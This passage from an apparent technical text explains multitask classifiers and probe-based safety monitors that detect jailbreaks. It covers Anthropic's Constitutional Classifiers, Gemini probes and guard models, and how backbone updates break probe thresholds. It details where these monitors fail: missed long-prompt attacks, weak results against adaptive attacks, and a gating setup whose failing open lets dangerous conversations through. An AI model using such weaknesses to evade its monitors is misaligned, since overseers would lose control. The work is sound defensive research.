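For the forum, a head that predicts "at risk but not about health" would concentrate training on the 50 messages that the first head misses. Collecting more such messages would probably help more than adding this head, because there are so few of them.

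### Refitting the head

In the refit test, the operator freezes the backbone, trains a new self-harm head on its output and tests that head on held-out messages. The test is more informative if she also tries a larger, nonlinear head and repeats both fits on an earlier backbone known to work.

| Result | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new head of the old kind recovers the performance | The old head was at fault | Replace the head |
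| Only the larger head recovers it | The backbone has the information, but the old kind of head can't read it | Use the larger head or retrain the backbone |
| Neither head recovers it, but both work on the earlier backbone | The backbone has lost the information or made it much harder to extract | Retrain the backbone with self-harm labels |
| Neither head works on either backbone | The labels are too few or too noisy | Collect better labels and repeat the test |

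The new head's training data must not contain the shortcut the operator wants to rule out. If she trained it on messages like the 1,000 above, it might learn the health feature again, and she would wrongly attribute the failure to the backbone. She could instead choose messages so that the health and self-harm labels agree only half the time.

A failed refit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different head, more labels or longer training might have recovered the information. Comparing the result with a refit on an earlier backbone helps because it shows what the same heads can learn from the same labels.

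*Legible Failures* (2026) gives evidence that a model's internal states can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. The paper studies *binding errors*, in which a language model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. In eight models from four families, the researchers trained a probe to identify the right answer from the internal states, then tested it on the trials that the model had failed. The probe picked the right answer from four options in 47% to 80% of those trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

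In these cases, the error came at least partly from how the model used the information, not from a failure to represent it. The setting differs from the forum's because a language model's output depends on many further layers rather than one small head. The probe also failed on between a fifth and a half of the trials, and it is unclear whether the information was missing in those trials or the probe couldn't detect it.

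### Choosing the auxiliary weight by the primary task

Setting λ to 0 is the extreme case of choosing an auxiliary task's weight. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) chooses this weight repeatedly throughout training, based on performance on the primary task's validation data.

Negative transfer is called *weak* if the auxiliary task does harm at its current weight λ but a better weight might avoid it, and *strong* if every λ above zero does harm.

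Their method, ForkMerge, periodically copies the model into two branches. One branch trains on the primary task alone, and the other trains on both tasks. After a fixed number of steps, the method merges the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_primary + λ·θ_joint

The method tries different values of λ between 0 and 1, keeps the one with the best primary validation score, and copies the merged model into two new branches. If joint training has only hurt the primary task since the last merge, the method can choose λ = 0 and discard the jointly trained branch.

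For one step of gradient descent, merging the weights is equivalent to training with an auxiliary weight of λ. The primary branch moves to θ − ηg_primary and the joint branch to θ − η(g_primary + g_auxiliary), so their weighted average is θ − η(g_primary + λg_auxiliary). Over many steps the equivalence is only approximate, but Jiang and colleagues found that choosing λ after every step would make the estimates noisy and more likely to overfit the validation data.

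They tested the method on DomainNet, where a model recognises 345 types of object in six styles of image, and treated each style as a task. When they trained the styles in pairs with equal weights, 23 of the 30 combinations of primary and auxiliary task produced negative transfer, but none did with ForkMerge. The next table shows accuracy when all the other styles served as auxiliary tasks.

| Primary task | Alone | Equal weights | ForkMerge |
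|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Paintings | 71.8% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Quick line drawings | 73.0% | 50.8% | 73.0% |
| Mean of all six | 69.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |

Paintings showed weak negative transfer, which a better choice of weights turned into a gain. On line drawings, where negative transfer was strong, ForkMerge did no better than training on that task alone but avoided a loss of 22 percentage points. On NYUv2, ForkMerge also reduced the average error for surface normals to 22.2 degrees, from 22.8 with separate training and 24.1 with equal weights.

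Jiang and colleagues found no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer, which supports testing the primary task directly instead of relying on conflict as a warning. Conflict can even help, because it may keep the model from overfitting the primary task's training data. Negative transfer was more likely when the auxiliary data made the training data as a whole less like the primary task's test data.

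ForkMerge protects the primary task only as well as the validation data represent it. Its DomainNet experiments used half of the original test set for validation, but the forum's operator has few self-harm labels and would have to choose λ from much noisier scores. If the health and self-harm labels also agreed on 90% of her validation messages, ForkMerge could favour a model that uses the health shortcut. She would need to include enough messages where the labels disagree, or give those messages more weight in the validation score.

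Goldfeder and colleagues apply a similar idea to the auxiliary labels. A second network generates a label for each photograph and receives a reward when training on its labels improves the primary task. Accuracy on the 20 categories rose to 76.2%, slightly above the 75.5% with human labels. However, they calculate the reward on batches from the training data, which protects less against overfitting than a separate validation set would.

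### Disagreement between tasks as an alarm

The tests so far need labels for the primary task. If two tasks describe the same thing, a contradiction between their outputs can reveal an error without labels. For example, if one head detects a ball in an image and another predicts a flat surface in the same place, at least one of them is wrong.

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, measure such contradictions for images of indoor scenes. They train extra networks to translate one task's output into another's, such as depth into surface normals. They then compare the translated output with the direct prediction. For task *k*, their *consistency energy* is

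E_k = average over the other tasks i of (|T_ik(y_i) − y_k| − μ_i)/σ_i

Here y_i and y_k are the two tasks' predictions, and T_ik translates the first into the form of the second. Subtracting the usual difference μ_i and dividing by its standard deviation σ_i puts all the comparisons on one scale. A high energy means the tasks' predictions differ more than usual.

The energy correlated with the actual error at 0.67, so it accounted for about 45% of its variation. It also distinguished familiar indoor scenes from street scenes and video-game images with an AUROC of 0.95, although those images differ greatly from the indoor scenes. A user could reasonably inspect an image because its energy is high, but low energy would be weak evidence that the predictions were right.

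Zamir and colleagues also found that a shared backbone doesn't automatically make predictions for different tasks agree. A conventional multitask network was much less consistent than networks trained with a penalty for contradictions. However, they measured the energy's correlation with error on separate networks. In a model with a shared backbone, one fault may affect several heads in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are correct.

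Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, reduce this problem by including the input image in the comparison. Their model uses one shared backbone to divide a street scene into objects and estimate depth. The edges of objects usually coincide with jumps in depth and with visible edges in the image. The detector compares each pair of these three sets of edges and raises an alarm if at least two of the three comparisons fall below their thresholds.

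At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, the method detected up to 100% of adversarially altered ones, depending on the strength of the alteration. That false-positive rate may still be too high in practice, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Klingner and colleagues also designed attacks that try to keep the edges consistent. They argue that such attacks are difficult because each change to the image also changes the outputs it has to match.

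A consistency check can't detect when a model makes the same mistake in two tasks. This is explicit in the scoring of CocoCon, a benchmark of 1,500 images from *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Maharana, Kamath and colleagues, 2023). CocoCon tests whether a model prefers a correct or an incorrect description of an image in different tasks. For example, one description might mention a keyboard and the other a laptop. The model counts as consistent if it prefers the correct description in both tasks or the incorrect one in both.

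Kosmos-2 answered only 44.8% of questions about the images correctly, but its answers were consistent with its captions in 70.9% of cases. The largest Unified-IO model answered 92.3% correctly and was consistent in 68.7% of cases. Ranking these two models by consistency would put the less accurate one first.

Training a model to be consistent doesn't solve this. Maharana and colleagues further trained the OFA model with and without an added consistency objective. The objective raised consistency between captions and answers from 81.1% to 83.8%, while accuracy on the questions went from 82.7% to 82.4%. *Taskology* (2020), which used consistency to improve several vision tasks, also warns that it doesn't guarantee correctness. If training rewards agreement, heads may learn to agree where a contradiction would have revealed an error.

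More recently, *Legible Failures* compared a model's answer with what a probe finds in its internal states. In the eight models tested, disagreement between the two separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95. The probe is trained on labelled examples but can then score new answers without labels.

The forum's tasks are less suited to this kind of alarm. A message about sport can show a risk of self-harm, and a message about health can be harmless, so neither combination of outputs is a contradiction. Zamir and colleagues worked mainly with tasks that make a prediction for every pixel, and left classification as an open problem. The operator could flag unusual combinations for human review, but the alarm would miss a self-harm head that copied the health feature, because the two outputs would always agree.

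She could instead compare the self-harm head with a model that doesn't use the same backbone. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, do this for language models by measuring how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and mathematics, this predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. A second model avoids faults in the shared backbone, but it can still make the same mistakes if both models learned from similar data.

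## How safety classifiers are built on another model's representations

Suppose the forum adds a chat assistant that runs on a large language model. The operator needs a classifier that catches dangerous requests to the assistant. She can run a second model for this, or she can use the representation the assistant has already computed. In the second case, the assistant becomes the shared backbone of a multitask model whose tasks are writing replies and detecting dangerous requests.

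Developers use four main designs:

| Design | What it shares | What safety training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Nothing with the assistant | The classifier's own layers |
| Retrained last layers | The assistant's layers up to a branching point | A copy of the last layer or layers |
| Activation probe | Every assistant layer up to the last one it reads | Only the probe's weights |
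| Guard model with several outputs | One backbone for several safety tasks | The shared backbone |

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate from the Claude language models they were built to protect. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7%, because a second model had to process the text.

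A branch or a probe avoids most of this extra computation. A branch passes the representation from one of the assistant's later layers through a retrained copy of the remaining layers, while the original layers go on to produce the reply. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum. Neither changes the assistant's weights. A guard model runs separately from the assistant, but its safety tasks share a backbone, as in the forum's original classifier.

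### Guard models with several outputs

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe an early guard model with eight small heads attached to one transformer. Five heads detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three detect severe forms of the first three. The researchers found that separate heads led to less interference between categories than a single layer with eight outputs, but they give no figures.

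In one experiment, Markov and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the backbone from representing public text differently from OpenAI's own traffic. When they trained on public and synthetic text, the penalty raised the AUPR for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.296 but lowered it for hate from 0.551 to 0.476. The mean over all eight categories rose from 0.458 to 0.533. That mean alone would hide the loss on hate, but it is easy to find because they report every category.

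The tasks in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) share even more. Its guard model identifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. It writes all three answers as text, so the tasks share the output layer as well as the backbone. The table compares this model with three single-task models on the paper's own test set. The scores are *F1*, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

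| Task | One model for all three | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Harmful replies | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusals | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Sharing representations hurt performance little here, and it raised the average score on harmful replies in public benchmarks from 76.4 to 82.4. The paper states that the joint model did better on everything except one refusal benchmark, but its results also show the separate model slightly ahead on harmful prompts. Differences this small could be due to chance.

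Rao and colleagues also tested using one output in place of another. Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard model, has no output for refusals, so they counted every reply it labelled harmless as a refusal. On one benchmark, its F1 was 90.8 for harmful replies but only 64.1 for refusals. A harmless reply to a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) may be either a refusal or a correct answer.

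Newer guard models differ in when they stop changing the backbone. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) first trains the whole model on safety judgements, then freezes the backbone and trains extra heads, so training one of these heads can't interfere with another. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) trains the backbone and the safety heads together.

Papers also differ in how they report results. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses an unweighted mean of F1 over benchmark tasks as its headline score, and *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) averages over all its labels. *LionGuard 2* breaks its results down by category. On one benchmark, it reports an F1 for OpenAI's moderation service of 61.4 on one level of self-harm content but 19.6 on one level of hateful content.

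### Anthropic's comparison of probes, branches and separate models

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested the first three designs on one task, detecting prompts that seek information about biological weapons. They trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included about 4,000 synthetic harmful prompts, some in forms that didn't appear in training, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used successfully against other Claude models.

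A language model has a representation for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, so a probe has to combine many representations into one score. The study compared three ways of doing this:

- The *mean probe* averages the representations of all the tokens and scores the result.
- The *moving-average probe* has the same training but scores every token separately. It keeps a running average, A_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·A_(t−1), where s_t is the score of token t, and reports the highest value that the average reaches.
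- The *suffix probe* adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text is harmful, and scores only the last token.

The difference matters most in long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are dangerous and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The plain average is 0.108, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The moving average rises to nearly 0.9 by the tenth dangerous token.

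Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these classifiers by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% only, with the rates on a logarithmic scale. Only very low rates are usable, because if the assistant receives a million harmless prompts a day, even a rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of them. Ordinary AUROC would have been a poor way to compare the classifiers because rates between 0.1% and 1% account for less than 1% of its area. The logarithmic scale gives that range half the weight.

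A classifier that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything above would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.99. On the logarithmic version, it would score only 0.5 out of 1. (Like ordinary AUROC, this version ignores the threshold in use.)

The next table shows how much computation each classifier adds, as a share of the main model's, and which separate models came closest to its performance.

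| Classifier | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate model costing 25% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |

The figures of 4.25% and 0.1% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. This suggests that the main model's features were already good enough for the task and that the classifier needed only modest training to use them.

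Cunningham, Peng and colleagues detect danger with a branch off the main model instead of training that model to write replies and detect danger at once. They say joint training might make the model worse at its main job, make it harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. Like the separate monitor for image quality, the branch prevents negative transfer, but it also prevents detection training from improving the shared features. They didn't measure how large either effect would be.

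It did find that *validation loss*, measured on data like the training data, was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar prompts. The classifiers with retrained last layers did as well on the test set as fully trained models with much lower validation losses, and far better than much smaller models with similar losses. Someone who chose a design by validation loss would therefore have rejected one of the best. The researchers attribute this to features from a larger model generalising better to new kinds of prompt.

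The study's main caveat is that nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The human testers had written their prompts against other models, without knowing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers against adaptive attacks, partly because a probe is part of the model under attack.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

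The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses both designs. A linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also processes the conversation. The system then combines the two raw scores:

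z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that, on an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe's training labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless passage and only one later becomes harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that passage. The training method therefore averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weights the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score. This weighting penalizes confident false alarms heavily and gives low-scoring positions little effect on the loss.

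The researchers compared classifiers on about 7,000 conversations in which testers tried to obtain harmful information. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than a small separate classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

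Two results suggest that the probe and the separate classifiers make different errors. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the separate classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores had with each other, though this doesn't prove that they miss different attacks. More direct evidence is that adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier stopped many more attacks than adding the other separate classifier did. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, so all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

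The errors aren't fully independent, though. The probe was trained on labels from another Claude-based classifier, so it may make the same mistakes.

The next table compares four versions of the whole system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
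|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system greatly reduces the extra compute, which Anthropic puts at about 1% if the system were applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, for which an earlier study reported 0.38%. The drop from the previous generation in the table is only about 32%, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final system.

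The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the system were only as robust as the two separate classifiers run in sequence, testers would have found at most one serious weakness in that many attempts nearly half the time. But they did spend more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system itself, a step the 2025 study had skipped.

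### The Gemini probes and long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because they can closely resemble ordinary questions about programming or computer security.

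Most of the probes trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. But the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error in the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, two of which contain long prompts.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
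| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum-score probe, 20 heads | 38.14% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token. The version trained only on short prompts had an overall error of 3.53% but missed 88% of the long attacks. The overall error doesn't reflect this partly because it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The validation data also contained no long prompts, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

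The attention probe missed attacks in long prompts. One of the maximum-score probes, which add up the highest score that each head gives to any token, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoided both problems by taking weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average.

All these probes used the same layer, so the shared representation contained enough information to detect the long attacks. Some probes failed because of how they combined that information. Comparing several probes on one backbone works here much like a refit test.

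No classifier was best on every test set. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks in multi-turn conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier, missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested combining them, with the probe classifying clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. One version had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

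### Larger models and more labels

If probes work because of the large model's features, they should work better on larger models. Wu and Wei (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets, covering false statements, flattery, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Each dataset pairs texts that differ only in the part that determines the label, so a probe can't rely on unrelated wording.

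They measured error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error of a probe on a model with N billion parameters followed

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 on the smallest model to 0.056 on the largest. Doubling the size reduced the error in all five model families, by 7% to 24%.

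With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and 0.5, which is chance:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels and B is a constant, 3,400 in this example. With 3,400 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.33 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.17 for one with 16 billion. A larger backbone thus improves the probe's best possible performance and reduces the number of labels it needs, which matters to an operator with few self-harm labels.

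The best type of probe depends on the number of labels. On a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, a probe that read one token at one layer did better than a probe that read every token at every layer when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels, and worse when there were more.

After fitting the formulas to a family's smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Such predictions help a team plan how many labels to collect, but they are based on AUROC, so they don't give an operating point. The formulas also describe performance on test data similar to the training data, and the Gemini probes failed on prompts unlike their training data.

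### What the safety classifier depends on

Sharing lets a cheap classifier use the features of a model that would be far too expensive to run a second time for every request. This is a strong reason for the forum's operator, who has few labels and a small budget, to use a probe or a branch. But her safety check then depends on a model that its developer built and maintains for another purpose.

Adding a separate classifier doesn't remove this dependence if the probe's score determines which conversations that classifier processes. Suppose a system like Constitutional Classifiers++ sends conversations with a probe score above −1 to the separate classifier, then flags those with a combined score above 0. If a dangerous conversation has a probe score of −3 and would get 6 from the separate classifier, its combined score would be 0.55·(−3) + 0.45·6 = 1.05, enough to flag it. But the separate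 classifier never processes the conversation because its probe score is below −1.

In this arrangement, it is easy to notice when the probe fails closed and passes all traffic on to the separate classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic during the month of real use, so passing on everything would give the classifier about 18 times as much work and sharply raise the computing bill. If the probe failed open and let traffic through without that second check, the bill and the refusal rate would both fall, and the system would seem to have improved.

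Freezing the shared layers also protects only the assistant. The safety loss can't damage it, but if the developer trains the assistant further without a safety loss, the probe may get worse even as the replies improve. A separate classifier that reads only text doesn't depend on the assistant's features, though it may need retraining if the assistant's style of reply changes. Wu and Wei state that each new model needs its own probe, which means collecting new labels and choosing the type of probe again.

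## What happens to safety probes when the backbone changes

Suppose the developer of the forum's assistant releases a new version. The operator installs it because it writes better replies, but she keeps the old probe and threshold. The probe is now applied to representations from a model it wasn't trained on. Researchers have studied this situation by adding artificial drift to a model's representations and by applying old probes after real model updates. Findings from the two kinds of study differ on what breaks.

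### How a shift in scores escapes AUROC

If the probe's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for harmless prompts and mean 3 for harmful ones, both with standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

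Now suppose an update moves every score by the same amount while the threshold stays at 2.326.

| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

When a backbone update moves the features of every prompt by the same amount, a linear probe's scores keep their order, so its AUROC stays the same.

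The upward shift can look like an improvement to an operator who tests only on known harmful prompts, because detection rises from 75% to 95%.

Scaling up the scores has a similar effect. If an update multiplies every score by 1.25, the share of harmless prompts flagged rises from 1% to 3.1%.

Strict thresholds make the problem worse because they are far out in the tail of the harmless scores. An upward shift of 1 multiplies a false-positive rate of 1% by 9.2, but multiplies a rate of 5% (a threshold of 1.645) by only 5.2.

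### Simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update instead of performing one. They trained a linear toxicity classifier on 7,000 online comments. For each comment, it read an *embedding*, here a language model's representation of the last token, scaled to length 1. They then altered the embeddings of 2,000 other comments by one of three methods, with σ setting the amount of drift, and scaled the results back to length 1:

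- random noise, drawn separately for each comment, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate
- a fixed shift, which adds the same randomly chosen vector of length σ to every embedding
- a rotation, which mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, at an angle of σ × 90°

The classifier's AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% while σ was below 0.01, but had dropped to about 0.50, no better than chance, by σ = 0.028. All three methods scored between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest drift.

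The classifier's confidence hardly reflected this. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.8. Noise can flip the sign of a score without making it small, and a large score of either sign gives a confident answer. (The paper's figures don't quite agree. It also reports an accuracy of 51.7%, with 38.4% of all comments both wrong and confident, which would make about 80% of the errors confident ones.)

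Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a drift of about 1°, which would make the collapse alarming, since almost any update could move an embedding that far. But noise in 896 coordinates adds up. Its typical length is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, and random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about 31°. The paper's own signal-to-noise calculation uses 0.36 for the squared length of the noise, which agrees with a length of 0.6. Its printed equations give these angles:

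| Method | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31° | 77° |
| Fixed shift | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

By the paper's own figures, even 31° of noise shouldn't reduce the classifier to chance. The paper puts the typical squared score at 1 and the variance added by noise at 0.36. If the scores are normally distributed and the AUROC starts between 0.85 and 0.90, that much noise leaves it between 0.80 and 0.84. The AUROC could fall to 0.52 if toxic and harmless comments differed by only about 0.0014 along the direction the classifier reads, in embeddings of length 1. The result would then show that this classifier depended on a very small difference, which other classifiers might not.

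The result for the fixed shift is harder to explain. The printed equation adds the same vector to every comment's embedding, so every score should move by the same amount, apart from small differences when the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. The AUROC should therefore barely change. Either the experiment differed from its description or something else caused the collapse.

The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate. By one measure of separation, the tuned model scored 3.12 and the untuned one 4.23. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. By contrast, Wu and Wei compared same-size versions of OLMo-3 and found that newly trained probes for detecting false statements made fewer errors on the tuned versions,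 however many labels the probes were trained on.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their method may not reflect how real updates change embeddings, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. Yet in the main text they predict that real updates are probably worse than the simulation.

### Sixteen public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested safety probes on 16 pairs of public models, each an older model and its successor. They trained a linear probe on the older model with 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set a threshold that flagged at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

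Shire and Kim say a probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. By these definitions, the probe failed closed in ten comparisons and open in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

The next table shows seven of the comparisons. A *base* model is trained only to continue text, while an *instruct* model is trained further to hold a conversation. That further training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies and continues with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies.

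| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
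| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The worst case was the update from the Mistral base model to its instruct version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is larger because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) If the forum's users sent the assistant 10,000 harmless prompts a day, the probe would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them instead of 100. If the probe's scores on harmless prompts were normally distributed and only their mean changed, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would cause this increase.

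With version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe failed in the opposite way, missing more harmful prompts. It caught 365 of every 1,000, down from 738. The input format didn't change, so it wasn't the cause. The update changed both the model's weights and its configuration, including how it encodes word positions, and Shire and Kim don't separate the effects of the two. This was the only such case among the 18, so it doesn't show how often updates cause this failure.

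The overall false-positive rate averages over many kinds of harmless prompt, so it can hide a large increase on one kind. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%. But the probe flagged more than twice as many safe prompts as before in XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and dangerous questions that resemble them.

### How firm are these counts?

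The smaller changes are hard to tell from chance. In some comparisons, the threshold came from only 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten of which scored above it, so a different thousand would have given a noticeably different threshold. Shire and Kim tested whether the probe missed its 1% target after an update by more than this sampling error caused before it. Of the seven updates they tested on one dataset, only those to the instruct versions of Mistral and Gemma-2 clearly produced a larger miss.

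With a target of 5%, fewer updates crossed the failure threshold. Five comparisons failed closed and one failed open. But six of the seven updates missed their target by more than sampling error. Shire and Kim don't know why the two tests give different results, but the result means a looser target isn't necessarily safer.

The experiment's two phases also differed in several ways. In Phase 1, eight of nine comparisons failed closed. In Phase 2, two of nine failed closed and one failed open. Every Phase 1 update started from a base model, and both models in each pair read plain text. Most Phase 2 updates were between instruct models, which read each prompt in their usual chat format. The lower failure count in Phase 2 could therefore come from the kind of update, the input format or the data.

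How the probe reads the prompt matters. The main experiments in Phase 2 averaged the representations of all the tokens in the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used only the last position of the formatted prompt, the probe failed open rather than closed after the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also reselected the layer for this variant, so the reading position may not explain the whole reversal.

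No written rule determined which models entered Phase 1, and Shire and Kim set the definitions of failure after seeing some of the results. The counts are good evidence that ordinary updates can ruin a threshold, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Fine-tuning on safety data

The operator might also change the backbone herself by fine-tuning the assistant on her own data. Shire and Kim tested this by fine-tuning one Mistral base model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They trained some versions on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and others on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies.

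Training on the safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF, moved the threshold's false-positive rate much further from its target than training on Alpaca did. After 25 training steps, the rate in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaged over layers and measured on a logarithmic scale, the gap between the actual and target rates was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large with the safety data, depending on the number of steps.

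A second safety dataset gave similar results, but some of its training conversations contained prompts from the test set, so PKU-SafeRLHF provides the cleaner evidence. Each version was trained only once, so it is unknown how much another run would differ.

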